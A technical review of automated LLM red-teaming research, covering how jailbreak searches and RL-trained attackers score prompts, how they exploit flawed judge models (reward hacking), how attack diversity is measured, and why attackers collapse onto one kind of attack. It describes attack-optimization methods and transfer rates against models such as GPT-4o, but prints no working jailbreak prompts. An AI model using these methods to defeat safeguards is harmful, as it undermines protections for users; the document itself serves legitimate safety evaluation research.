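A refusal hides how close a prompt came to working, just as a flag in an ordinary program hides how close an input came to meeting a condition. Suppose three requests have a 0.1%, 5% and 40% chance of getting the in-car assistant to start its reply by agreeing to recommend a restaurant below the minimum rating. If it declines all three, a keyword check scores each of them 0, even though the third was much closer to working than the first.

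The target's token probabilities can restore a graded score. Methods such as AutoDAN choose a phrase of agreement and calculate −log p, where p is the probability that the target starts its reply with that phrase. For the three requests this gives 6.9, 3.0 and 0.9, and a search can use these values much like branch distance.

*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes a search built around this score. In each round, an attacker model writes 16 prompts from a set of instructions, and the program sorts them by −log p. A second model explains why the better prompts did better, and a third revises the instructions. When the researchers ran this search and PAIR for 15 rounds each against Llama 2 7B, 37% of the new method's successes came after the third round, compared with 11% of PAIR's. The two methods differ in more than their scores, so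 the researchers' other test isolates the effect of the ranking better. They reversed the order of the prompts before asking for an explanation, and the success rate fell.

A phrase of agreement is only a proxy for a harmful answer. On a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training against attacks, −log p stayed well above zero throughout, and the successful replies didn't start with the phrase. Some started with a refusal and then complied. The search still succeeded on 44% of goals, perhaps because −log p was lower on average for successful attempts than for failed ones.

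The necessary probabilities aren't available for most commercial models, so Sabbaghi and colleagues calculated the score on open models and sent the resulting prompts to closed ones. When they used Llama 2 for scoring, the single best-scoring prompt worked on GPT-4o for 34% of goals. Trying every prompt from the search, up to 240 per goal, raised this to 94%. The Llama 2 score helped produce good prompts but was much worse at picking the best one for GPT-4o.

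### Zero for every refusal, or a small penalty?

LASH combines existing attacks. It first runs PAIR, TAP and an extension of AutoDAN with small budgets. A language model then blends their prompts according to a list of weights, which a genetic algorithm evolves with eight candidates per generation. The fitness score is 0 for any reply that contains a refusal phrase. A judge model rates all other replies from 0 to 10 on how fully they meet the request.

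The first stage saves calls to the judge, but it also gives every refused blend the same score. If the target refuses all eight candidates, the choice of which to keep is arbitrary. LASH avoids much of this problem by starting from prompts that other attacks have already improved. It averaged 18 to 28 queries per request on five of the six targets, but 62 on GPT-5.4-nano, where it also had its lowest success rate, 31%.

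ToxSearch-S, the version of ToxSearch with species, treats refusals more leniently by multiplying their moderation score by 0.85. Shelar and Desell chose this soft penalty to discourage refusals without removing the refused prompts from the search. The table compares the two approaches using invented scores on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Reply | Original score | Refusals set to 0 | Refusals multiplied by 0.85 |
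|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 0.10 | 0 | 0.085 |
| Refusal that gives away part of the answer | 0.40 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Evasive answer with no refusal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Full answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Scoring every refusal as zero ranks the evasive answer above the refusal that revealed something. Applying the penalty instead keeps all four replies in their original order.

The penalty can preserve differences between refusals but can't create them. ToxSearch-S scores only the reply, so two prompts that draw the same stock refusal get the same score, however close either came to working. The penalty also misses some refusals, such as long ones, because in the latest version Shelar and Desell apply it only to replies that have at most four sentences, end in a full stop or question mark, and match one of 78 patterns.

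### Noise can hide real differences

Repeated sampling turns a judge's yes/no verdicts into a graded score, because a prompt that works three times in ten ranks above one that works once. But it needs many tries when success is rare. Suppose one prompt succeeds 2% of the time and another 10%. The first fails all five of five tries with probability 0.98⁵, or 0.90, and the second with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. With five tries each, the better prompt scores higher only 38% of the time. The two tie 56% of the time, usually at zero, and the worse prompt scores higher 6% of the time.

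Trying each prompt 50 times would put them in the right order about 94% of the time, but a population of 20 prompts would then need 1,000 queries per generation. Nafi and colleagues avoid the noise by setting the target's temperature to zero, so that it always gives its most likely reply. Repeated sampling is then useless because every try gives the same reply, and a prompt with a 40% chance of success in ordinary use may fail every time.

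Noise also makes the winners look better than they are, because a search tends to select lucky results. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *SAGE* while improving the instructions for a mental-health chatbot. In each of eight rounds, they tested up to three new versions on real users and kept the best if it beat the current one. The winners' measured gains implied a total rise of 29.4% in the share of users who came back the next day. After correcting for lucky winners, they estimated the rise at 13.2%.

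### How flat are the scores in practice?

Zhao and colleagues plotted the judge's scores during TAP searches for two goals. The scores were mostly flat and reached their peak in a single step. The researchers conclude that optimisation methods are inherently flawed for this task, but two goals are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

Some of the flatness may come from the judge. Zhao and colleagues' own judge, for example, is instructed to give the lowest rating to any reply that contains any form of refusal, so it scores all refusals the same, as a binary flag would. Sabbaghi and colleagues measured token probabilities and found more gradual change. Averaged over 50 goals, the best value of −log p fell until about the tenth round on each of four targets. A target can therefore move closer to compliance while its replies still look like identical refusals.

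More evidence of plateaus comes from Sun and Karafili, in *An Evolutionary Black-Box Framework for Adversarial Prompt Generation in Large Language Models*. They tested a genetic algorithm and a search that uses only mutation, both of which change individual words. The fitness score has three parts:

- 0.2 times the similarity between the prompt and the goal.
- 0.8 times a scaled harmfulness score from Llama Guard, which reads both the prompt and the reply.
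- A bonus of 0.1 for signs of a cooperative reply, such as a numbered list.

Sun and Karafili tracked both searches for 64 generations on one goal that Llama 2 was known to resist. Fitness rose early on, then plateaued for increasingly long stretches. They therefore limited their main experiments to eight generations per goal.

The plot is weaker evidence than the random walks in software testing because it shows the progress of a search that favours its best prompts, and such curves usually flatten as improvements get harder to find. Fitness also stayed below about 0.25 in both searches. Similarity to the goal can contribute 0.2 on its own, so some of the early progress may have come from prompts that resembled the goal more closely, without the replies becoming more harmful.

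The eight-generation limit matters most on difficult targets. With Llama 2's default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), the mutation-only search avoided a refusal on 30% of goals. It hit the limit on the other 70%, and the experiment doesn't show how many of those would have succeeded with more generations.

Training with GRPO also stalls when all the attacks in a group get the same reward. That was most common at the start of Tava's first study, where the share of groups with mixed results rose from 39% to 89%. About 4% of attacks succeeded during the first three updates, so about half the groups would have contained a success if every goal had been equally hard. The share was only 39%, probably because successes were concentrated on the easier goals.

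### Ways off a plateau

A graded score is the most direct remedy, but it can make noise look like progress. Suppose four attacks all fail, and a judge gives them rewards of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04. The last reply may be slightly more harmful, or the judge may just be inconsistent. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is tiny here, so the last attack gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had been the only success in the group.

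Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) reduce this effect in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* by adding 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing. The advantage in the example falls to 0.14, while a lone success worth 1 among three zeros still gets an advantage of 1.41. They also drop any group whose rewards are almost identical. The researchers, at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, train attackers against guardrails, the filters and checks placed around a language model.

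Liu and colleagues also give partial credit to attacks that reach the model, even if it refuses. Some targets have an input filter that can block a request before it reaches the model. If blocked requests and refusals both earned nothing, an attacker would get no credit for passing the filter. The partial credit works like approach level in software testing, which rewards an input for meeting an outer condition even if it has not yet met the inner one.

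The goals also get harder. Training begins with detailed goals that give the attacker a lot of help, and vaguer ones become available as the attacker succeeds. Both measures are sensible responses to a plateau, but Liu and colleagues' experiments don't show how much either one helps, because they compare ways of checking attacks and replies.

A search can also change its behavior when progress stops. ToxSearch-S is supposed to widen its search by taking parents from three species once its best score has gone five generations without improving. But the published formula checks the average score first, and if that has been level or falling over the last five generations, the search breeds within its best species. When the best and average scores are both level, the formula would therefore narrow the search when it needs to widen. In the accompanying text, five generations without a better best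 score always trigger the wider search, so the program may not follow the formula exactly. Shelar and Desell used the same switching scheme in every version they compared, so their results don't show whether it helps.

A search can also bring in new prompts. Sun and Karafili add ten new candidates per generation to the genetic algorithm and seven to the mutation-only search, which amounts to a small restart. Restarting from scratch is simpler and accounts for much of PAIR's strength. But when Zhao and colleagues gave PAIR and TAP three restarts, both still did worse than DAGR, a method they designed to make large jumps.

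DAGR has an attacker model write a new prompt as different as possible from those already tried, then several close variations on it. With 24 prompts per goal, it succeeded on 75% of goals using five new prompts and 19 variations, but on 55% using either one new prompt and 23 variations or 24 new prompts and no variations. When a search reaches a plateau, it therefore seems to help both to try a very different prompt and to search for variations close to it. But the test was probably small, since all the success rates are multiples of 5%.

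Finally, a program can stop before it uses its full budget. Tava's training program skips an update if fewer than 64 attacks come from groups with mixed results, and it ends the run after six skips in a row. Neither happened in his three runs.

### Where the comparison with a landscape fails

When a language model rewrites a prompt, it could produce almost any text, so the prompt's neighbours are better described by a probability distribution than by a fixed list. A plateau therefore has no clear boundary. The search can leave it in one step if the model writes something very different, and how long the search stays there depends on how often that happens.

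The moves aren't symmetrical either. A model can easily cut a long story down to a plain question, but it will rarely turn that question back into the same story. In PAIR, the likely next prompts also change after every attempt because the attempt is added to the attacker's input.

The landscape therefore depends on the model that rewrites the prompts as well as the target and the judge. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) reports a similar effect when a language model writes candidate algorithms. The landscapes were rugged, with many local optima of similar fitness, and their structure varied significantly between tasks and between language models. If researchers measured neutrality along random walks through adversarial prompts, as Sahin and colleagues did for web services, the results would apply only to the combination of models and judge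 they tested.

Zhu and colleagues studied prompts for three ordinary tasks without deciding which prompts count as neighbours. They compared pairs of prompts to see how quickly the similarity in accuracy disappeared as the prompts' meanings diverged. It disappeared quickly on two tasks, which suggests a rugged landscape, but persisted across about four times the distance on the third. These results didn't establish which search to use, because different methods did best on the two rugged tasks.

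Zhu and colleagues' results may not carry over to adversarial prompts. They scored each prompt on dozens or hundreds of questions, so a score could take many values between total failure and total success. A yes/no judge that reads one reply to an adversarial prompt can give only two scores. Even if similar prompts have similar chances of success, one reply per prompt won't show it.

### How a search exploits its judge

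A graded score is useful only if higher scores lead towards real failures. The judge is the test oracle, so a search or a trained attacker can raise the score by finding replies that the judge gets wrong.

*ATTCK-R* (2026) compared a judge model with human labels on 279 replies. The judge wrongly flagged 15 of the 157 harmless replies, a false positive rate of 9.6%, and missed 18 of the 122 harmful ones, a false negative rate of 14.8%. If a share s of attacks really succeed, the measured success rate is:

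**(1 − false negative rate) × s + false positive rate × (1 − s)**

| True share of attacks that succeed | Measured share | Flagged replies that are really harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | 0% |
| 10% | 17.2% | 50% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 90% |

The errors do the most damage when real successes are rare, as they are on a plateau. Stopping the search at the first flagged reply makes this worse. If errors are independent, ten harmless replies have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success.

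*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found much higher error rates. It used 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from several attacks on four targets. Human labellers agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) Four other judges rated a sample of these replies, half of them harmful, and on average did only slightly better than guessing.

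One of them, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful reply scores higher than a random harmless one, so a search that tried to maximize JailJudge's score would have had almost no useful guidance toward harmful replies.

These figures exaggerate how badly judges do in general, because the researchers labelled only flagged replies, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. But a search also keeps only flagged replies, so its results may contain far more mistakes than a test on ordinary replies would suggest.

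The clearest example is Best-of-N, an attack that randomly changes a prompt's characters and tries up to 10,000 times, which gives it many chances to collect false positives. In one comparison it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. Human ratings also showed no consistent increase in harm as the attacks progressed, so the attacks may have been partly optimising for the judge's errors.

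Training can exploit a judge more systematically, because every false success makes similar outputs more likely. The best measurements come from models trained on ordinary tasks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. When the judge agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of decisions, the reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Using a judge with 92% agreement reduced the exploitation but did not end it.

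*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, notes that a model can exploit a judge's flaw only if it can produce whatever triggers the error. When a judge wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", training cut the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. A flaw that worked only half the time went unexploited because the advantage was too small.

An attacker model affects the judged text only indirectly, because the target writes the reply, but it can still learn prompts that lead the target to produce replies the judge wrongly flags. Sun and Karafili's bonus for numbered lists has a weakness of this kind, because a harmless list earns it too.

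Attackers can also find gaps in the task itself. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the attacker had to hide a given piece of personal information from a detector. An attack that left the information out would look like a perfect evasion, so their system gives no credit unless the prescribed value is present. In another test, the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, credited attacks with breaking a policy that the replies hadn't broken. Manual checks of early runs showed that the rewards could overstate real successes.

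### Checking the judge

The simplest safeguard is to use one judge to guide the search and another to count successes. LASH uses GPT-4o-mini for both, so its results may include replies that only that model would count as successes. Sun and Karafili separate the two, but their final check is weaker than their guide. Their search stops as soon as a reply contains no refusal phrase, even if Llama Guard classifies the reply as harmless. Padmakumar and colleagues used separate detectors in some of their final tests, which was especially useful because the judge during training was either a small model or the target itself.

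Changing the judge can greatly change the results. When Zhao and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the judge, PAIR's success rate against GPT-3.5 rose from 22% to 76% of goals, while its rate against a small Llama model fell from 24% to 14%. The same judge guided each search and counted its successes, so these changes could reflect better guidance, different counting, or both.

Adding judges helps less than it might seem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes almost unanimous but wrong. On replies that all the other judges misclassified, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

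The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged replies are really harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is really harmful is 22% with one flagged reply, 71% with five and 92% with ten. Replies to the same goal probably share errors, so the true gain would be smaller.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested which known weaknesses a model exploits when it trains against a particular judge, so that developers can also screen judges for flaws before training starts.

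Human review is still the most reliable way to check whether an attack worked, but it is slow. Sabbaghi and colleagues read every apparent success, which was feasible with 50 goals per target. Tava's three runs produced 110,592 training attacks, so people could realistically check only a sample.

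## How can the diversity of adversarial prompts be measured?

A thousand successful attacks could expose a thousand different weaknesses in the target, or the same weakness a thousand times. The success rate would be the same either way, so researchers also measure how varied the attacks are. Their measures don't always agree, as two small sets of requests to the in-car assistant show. The first set covers five topics in one style:

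- Please find me a restaurant that is open now.
- Please find me a pharmacy that is open now.
- Please find me a garage that is open now.
- Please find me a hotel that is open now.
- Please find me a museum that is open now.

The second covers one topic in five styles:

- Polite: Please find me a restaurant that is open now.
- Curt: Nearest open restaurant, quickly.
- Slang: Yo, where can we grab some food right now?
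- Authority: As your fleet manager, I require a list of restaurants still serving.
- Hypothetical: Suppose a driver got hungry at midnight; where could he eat?

| Measure | Five topics, one style | One topic, five styles |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, up to word pairs (lower is more varied) | 0.82 | 0 |
| Mean Jaccard distance between word pairs | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Share of the five topics covered | 100% | 20% |
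| Entropy over the five styles | 0 | 1 |

Testers need the first set to learn which services the assistant handles badly, and the second set to learn which phrasings confuse it.

### Shared wording

The first three measures count n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring words. BLEU, a score designed for machine translation, measures the share of a text's n-grams that also appear in reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the other prompts in the set as references. In the first set, eight of each prompt's nine words and six of its eight word pairs appear in another prompt, so the set's Self-BLEU score is the geometric mean of 8/9 and 6/8, which is 0.82. The prompts in the second set share no word pairs, so their score is 0.

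Papers calculate Self-BLEU differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Wang and colleagues describe a version that compares each prompt only with earlier ones, while *PersonaTeaming* (2026) counts only single-word matches.

The Jaccard distance between two prompts is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct n-grams that appear in both. Any two prompts in the first set share six of their ten distinct word pairs, so the distance between them is 0.4.

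*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses Jaccard similarity to remove near-duplicates. It counts a successful prompt as new only if its similarity to every earlier success is below 1/3. The prompts in the first set have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, so this rule would keep only one of the five and lose four topics.

Distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs in a set divided by the total number of word pairs, or 16/40 for the first set. Even Distinct-2 and Self-BLEU can rank methods differently. *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared two earlier attack methods, CALM and GBRT. CALM looked more varied on Self-BLEU (0.23 against 0.40, where lower is better), but GBRT looked more varied on Distinct-2 (0.65 against 0.44, where higher is better). This may be because Distinct-2 also penalises repetition within a prompt and tends to fall as the amount of text grows.

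### Distance between meanings

*Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026) measures the diversity of a set of prompts as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a prompt, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The average distance over all pairs of prompts can fail to reveal clusters. Suppose ten prompts form two groups of five, with identical embeddings within each group and a distance of 0.9 between the groups. Of the 45 pairs, 25 cross between groups, so the mean distance is 0.5. Ten prompts that are all 0.5 apart have the same mean. The distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour distinguishes the two sets, because it is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

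*RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses nearest neighbours in this way. It also tests several measures on real jailbreak prompts, in a larger version of the restaurant comparison. Three sets of prompts each applied one template to many topics, and three others each applied many templates to one topic. The table shows the average results for each kind of set, and higher values mean more variety.

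| Measure | One template, many topics | Many templates, one topic | Many of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (1 − Self-BLEU) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary text embeddings | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard embeddings | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| DuoGuard embeddings | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3Guard embeddings | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Ordinary embeddings agreed with the wording measure, so they reflected the template more than the topic. The last three rows use embeddings from safety classifiers, which take both the prompt and the response as input. Ding and colleagues expected these embeddings to reflect the harmful topic and not the style, but only Llama Guard's clearly did. They chose Llama Guard partly because it gave the expected pattern on these prompts, so the test doesn't show how well it would work on other prompts.

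*Reverse Constitutional AI* scores diversity by combining three equally weighted measures: embedding distance, variety of wording and a model's rating of how varied the strategies are. The score can stay the same while one measure rises and another falls.

### Topics, categories and strategies

Researchers can also count clusters of prompts. Hu and colleagues apply density-based clustering to the prompts' embeddings, then count each cluster, and each prompt outside the clusters, as one topic. As with species counts, the total depends heavily on the distance limit.

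Hu and colleagues measure coverage without a grid, using a list of 14 categories of harm. They count a category as covered if more than 10% of the prompts written for it succeed and are not near-duplicates. Coverage can fall while the number of topics rises. One version of their attacker model covered 13 categories, with an average of 182 topics in each. Another, trained on less repetitive examples, covered 12 categories but averaged 346 topics. The second version found more topics at every distance limit the researchers tried, and covered only one fewer category.

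Wang and colleagues use a looser definition of coverage. Their grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, and any prompt can fill a cell, even if the attack fails. Coverage also depends on which model assigns the labels. When a different language model relabelled the attack styles, the QD-scores of three training methods fell by 2% to 14%, though their ranking stayed the same. A full grid can still be repetitive, as Rainbow Teaming's was without its similarity check.

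Coverage treats a category with one prompt the same as a category with a thousand. Entropy takes the shares into account:

**normalised entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K**

Here pᵢ is the share of attacks that use strategy i, and K is the number of strategies on the list. The result is 0 if every attack uses the same strategy and 1 if the attacks are spread evenly over all K strategies. An even split between two of eight strategies gives log 2 / log 8, or 0.33.

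### Test set diameter

*Test Set Diameter* (Feldt, Poulding and colleagues, 2015) uses file compression to measure the variety of a whole set of software tests, which avoids having to choose n-grams, embeddings or categories. Compression shortens text by storing repeated passages only once, so a test that barely increases the compressed size of the set is mostly repetition.

Let C(X) be the compressed size of the whole set X, and C(x) the compressed size of a single test x. The main formula is:

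**(C(X) − smallest C(x)) / largest C(X without x)**

Suppose every request in the restaurant example compresses to 100 bytes on its own. The five similar requests might compress to 140 bytes together, and any four of them to 130. The result is (140 − 100)/130, or 0.31. The five differently worded requests might compress to 450 bytes, and any four to 365, for a result of 0.96. (These sizes are invented.)

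The diameter is the largest value that this formula gives for the set or any of its subsets. The number of subsets doubles with each added test, so Feldt and colleagues use a shortcut that removes one test at a time. The amount of computation still grows with the square of the number of tests.

A tester can apply the compression-based measure to inputs, outputs or records of what the program did, in any format. A compressor detects repeated strings but not repeated meanings, so a set of paraphrases can look varied. Long inputs also look more varied because they have more room to differ. In early trials, the selection method picked the longest inputs first, so the researchers ran a further comparison using only inputs of similar length.

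Compression ratio is a simpler score: a set's original size divided by its compressed size. A higher ratio means more repetition. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) prefers it to Self-BLEU, which compares every pair of texts and is slow even for a few hundred. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found only a weak correlation between the two measures, so they aren't interchangeable.

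### Attack diversity retention

Most of these measures describe a set of prompts at one moment. Attack diversity retention (ADR) measures how much of an attacker model's original variety remains after training. Tava calculates it from eight attacks on each of 26 goals, written before training and again at each checkpoint:

**ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)**

- u is the number of training updates so far, and 0 means before training.
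- b is a goal.
- d_b(u) is the mean cosine distance between all pairs of valid attacks written for goal b after u updates.
- Both sums run over the goals that have at least two valid attacks at both points.

Suppose two goals have mean distances of 0.20 and 0.30 before training, and 0.10 and 0.20 afterwards. ADR is (0.10 + 0.20)/(0.20 + 0.30) = 0.6, so the attacks have kept 60% of their original spread. A value above 1 means the attacks have become more varied.

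ADR compares only attacks on the same goal, so an attacker that used the same eight templates for every goal could keep an ADR of 1. Because ADR is relative, two attackers with the same value can differ greatly in absolute variety if one started with a wider spread.

### When wording and embeddings disagree

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured diversity in both embeddings and wording during training. In a run that trained the attacker and defender together, ADR fell to 0.55 after 24 iterations (95% interval 0.49 to 0.61), but the mean Jaccard distance between three-word sequences stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 times its value at the first iteration.

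The wording measure had little room to increase because its first value was already 0.95 out of 1, meaning that attacks on the same goal shared very few three-word sequences. Changing every third word of a prompt removes all the three-word sequences it shares with the original, even if the attack stays the same.

The attacks' openings converged, and over the last four iterations 83% to 88% of the run's training attacks began with the same four words. The Jaccard measure barely reflects this. A 50-word prompt contains 48 three-word sequences, so if two such prompts share only their first four words, they have two sequences out of 94 in common and a distance of 0.98. The shared opening doesn't depend on the embedding model, so it is useful evidence that the attacks really became more alike.

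Strategy labels and embeddings can also give different measures of diversity. Two runs in Tava's first study ended with almost the same ADR, 0.64 and 0.62. In one run, 79% of successful attacks used hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, and normalised entropy was between 0.29 and 0.38 over the last four updates. In the other, no strategy accounted for more than 32% of successful attacks, and entropy never fell below 0.60. An attacker can therefore use several strategies but write each in much the same way.

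Tava's strategy labels aren't fully independent evidence, because the program gives each attack the label whose description is closest to it in the same embedding space that ADR uses.

### Correcting for prompt length

Some of the fall in ADR may come from longer prompts. Before any training in Tava's first study, the mean distance between attacks on the same goal was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. Greater length therefore biases embedding distance downward, the opposite of its effect on test set diameter. In the run that trained both models, the average attack grew from 221 to 311 characters.

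Tava corrects for this by sorting pairs of attacks into bands by average length. He calculates the mean distance within each band, then combines the bands using the same weights before and after training.

Suppose short pairs have a mean distance of 0.25 and long pairs 0.20, and half the pairs are in each band. The overall mean is 0.225. If training makes 90% of the pairs long without changing the mean distance in either band, the overall mean falls to 0.205 and ADR to 0.91. The corrected ADR stays at 1 because each band's weight is fixed at one half.

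In the second study, the length correction raised ADR from 0.55 to 0.68, but on a fresh set of attacks from the same attacker, ADR rose only from 0.52 to 0.54. Length therefore explains at most part of the fall, and how much is uncertain. The correction is also rough because most pairs are in the longest band, which has no upper limit. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* suggests cutting all texts to the length of the shortest, but this could remove the request from an adversarial prompt.

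### Prompts, strategies, responses and weaknesses

Like software testers, red teamers choose what to measure diversity on as well as how to measure it. *A Survey of the Metrics, Uses, and Subjects of Diversity-Based Techniques* (2023) covers software testing methods that compare test inputs, for example, and others that compare the requirements the tests exercise.

| What varies | Measures | What they can miss |
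|---|---|---|
| Wording of prompts | Self-BLEU, Jaccard distance, Distinct-2, compression | Rewordings of one attack look varied |
| Meaning of prompts | Embedding distance, ADR, topic clusters | Topic, style and length are mixed together |
| Strategies | Entropy, coverage of attack styles | Strategies that nobody listed |
| Responses | Coverage of harm categories, test set diameter of outputs | Different harms can come from one weakness |
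| Underlying weaknesses | No direct measure | – |

Varied prompts can still produce the same response. All five restaurant requests in the second set, for example, might get the same recommendation. Even varied responses can come from a single weakness. If the assistant ignores opening hours whenever a driver seems to be in a hurry, this could send drivers to closed restaurants, pharmacies and garages. Two attacks probably exploit the same weakness if a narrow fix for one also stops the other, but none of the measures in the table tests this.

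The best evidence on whether wording and embeddings reflect strategy comes from mathematics. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether 80 pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. The researchers then reworded solutions without changing the approach. Measured by either word-pair or embedding distance, even small changes in wording or notation moved same-approach solutions further apart than the original pairs with different approaches.

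In a second test, Lee and colleagues used a language model to label the approaches and checked five diversity measures against its labels. The measures usually distinguished sets with two approaches from sets with one, but were much worse at distinguishing three from two or four from three. If the same holds for adversarial prompts, these measures could show that an attacker was using only one strategy, but not that it had stopped using two of its five strategies.

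Feldt and colleagues provide the most direct evidence linking diversity to distinct failures. On four ordinary programs, tests chosen for a large diameter covered more code and found more faults than tests chosen at random, even though the method looked only at the inputs. The faults were planted in the code, so the researchers could count them. Red teamers rarely have a list of known weaknesses, so they can't easily check which diversity measure best predicts how many separate weaknesses a set of attacks will find.

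## Why do trained attackers settle on one kind of attack?

An attacker model trained only to succeed gains nothing by keeping a kind of attack that works slightly less often than another. Suppose kind A succeeds 60% of the time and kind B 50%. If the attacker uses A for a share s of its attacks and B for the rest, its expected success rate is 0.6s + 0.5(1 − s), or 0.5 + 0.1s. This is highest when s = 1, so the attacker does best by using only A. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) write the basic red-teaming objective this way in *Stable-GFlowNet* and warn that it leads to mode collapse, in which an attacker concentrates on a few kinds of attack even though others would still succeed.

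### How an early lead grows

Training can also favour one of two equally good kinds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified learner that adjusts one score per outcome. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and its advantage aᵢ is its reward minus the learner's average reward, then log(pᵢ/pⱼ) changes at the rate:

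**pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ**

Suppose attacks A and B both succeed half the time, C never succeeds, and the attacker starts with 30% A, 10% B and 60% C. Its average success rate is 20%, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A pulls further ahead of B at a rate of 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06, even though it is no better, because the attacker writes A three times as often and training therefore reinforces it three times as often.

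Sinha and colleagues' formula for collapse depends on worse outcomes being present, although they call collapse unavoidable even when rewards are equal. As C disappears, the average approaches 50%, both advantages approach zero, and A's lead grows ever more slowly. With only A and B, that lead would change only through random variation in the samples. The effect can still be large in practice. On a small grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one.

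### What a drift penalty preserves

Training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With r(x) as the judge's average score for prompt x, the attacker maximises:

**Σ π(x) r(x) − λ Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))**

The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one prompt to another gains nothing, so the derivative with respect to π(x) must have the same value, c, for every prompt:

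**r(x) − λ(log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + 1) = c**

Solving for π(x) gives:

**π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) / Z**

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) gives the same optimum for red teaming, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that it is unique. If all prompts of one kind succeed equally often, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the kind's total share is multiplied by that factor too.

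Suppose A starts at 10% and B at 90%, with success rates of 60% and 50% as before. The optimum multiplies the ratio of A to B by exp(0.1/λ).

| Penalty weight λ | Ratio of A to B multiplied by | A's share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | over 99.9% |

Halving the weight squares the multiplier, so a modest change in the weight can turn an attacker that mixes attacks into one that almost always uses the same attack. If A and B succeeded equally often, they would keep their starting ratio at any weight.

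GRPO also weakens the penalty by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. When half the attacks succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing by it doubles every difference in reward, which has the same effect as halving λ. When successes are rare, the standard deviation is smaller and the penalty is even weaker.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that such a penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum never gives any option a probability of zero. The formula does keep every probability above zero, but some can be too small to be useful to a tester. With λ = 0.01, the attacker in the example would write an attack of kind B about once in every 2,450 attempts.

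A real model may also be unable to reach the optimum. If every prompt either always works or always fails, the ideal attacker under a very weak penalty is the starting model with the failures removed, so it still produces every kind of attack that works. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model may have no weights that produce exactly this distribution. Training then tends towards the attainable model that succeeds most often, which may repeat a few reliable attacks. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

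### Collapse in co-training

The attackers in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments did become narrow. Their method, AdvGRPO, first trains an attacker alone, then alternates between the attacker and a defender, training each for ten steps at a time. The attacker trains first because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones, so a defender facing an untrained attacker soon dominates. The defender earns rewards for safe replies to harmful requests and for useful replies to harmless ones, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

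After co-training with a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the defender, Qwen2.5 7B, gave harmful replies to fewer prompts. The share fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the last drop was smaller because the defender had seen too narrow a range of attacks, but they didn't test this.

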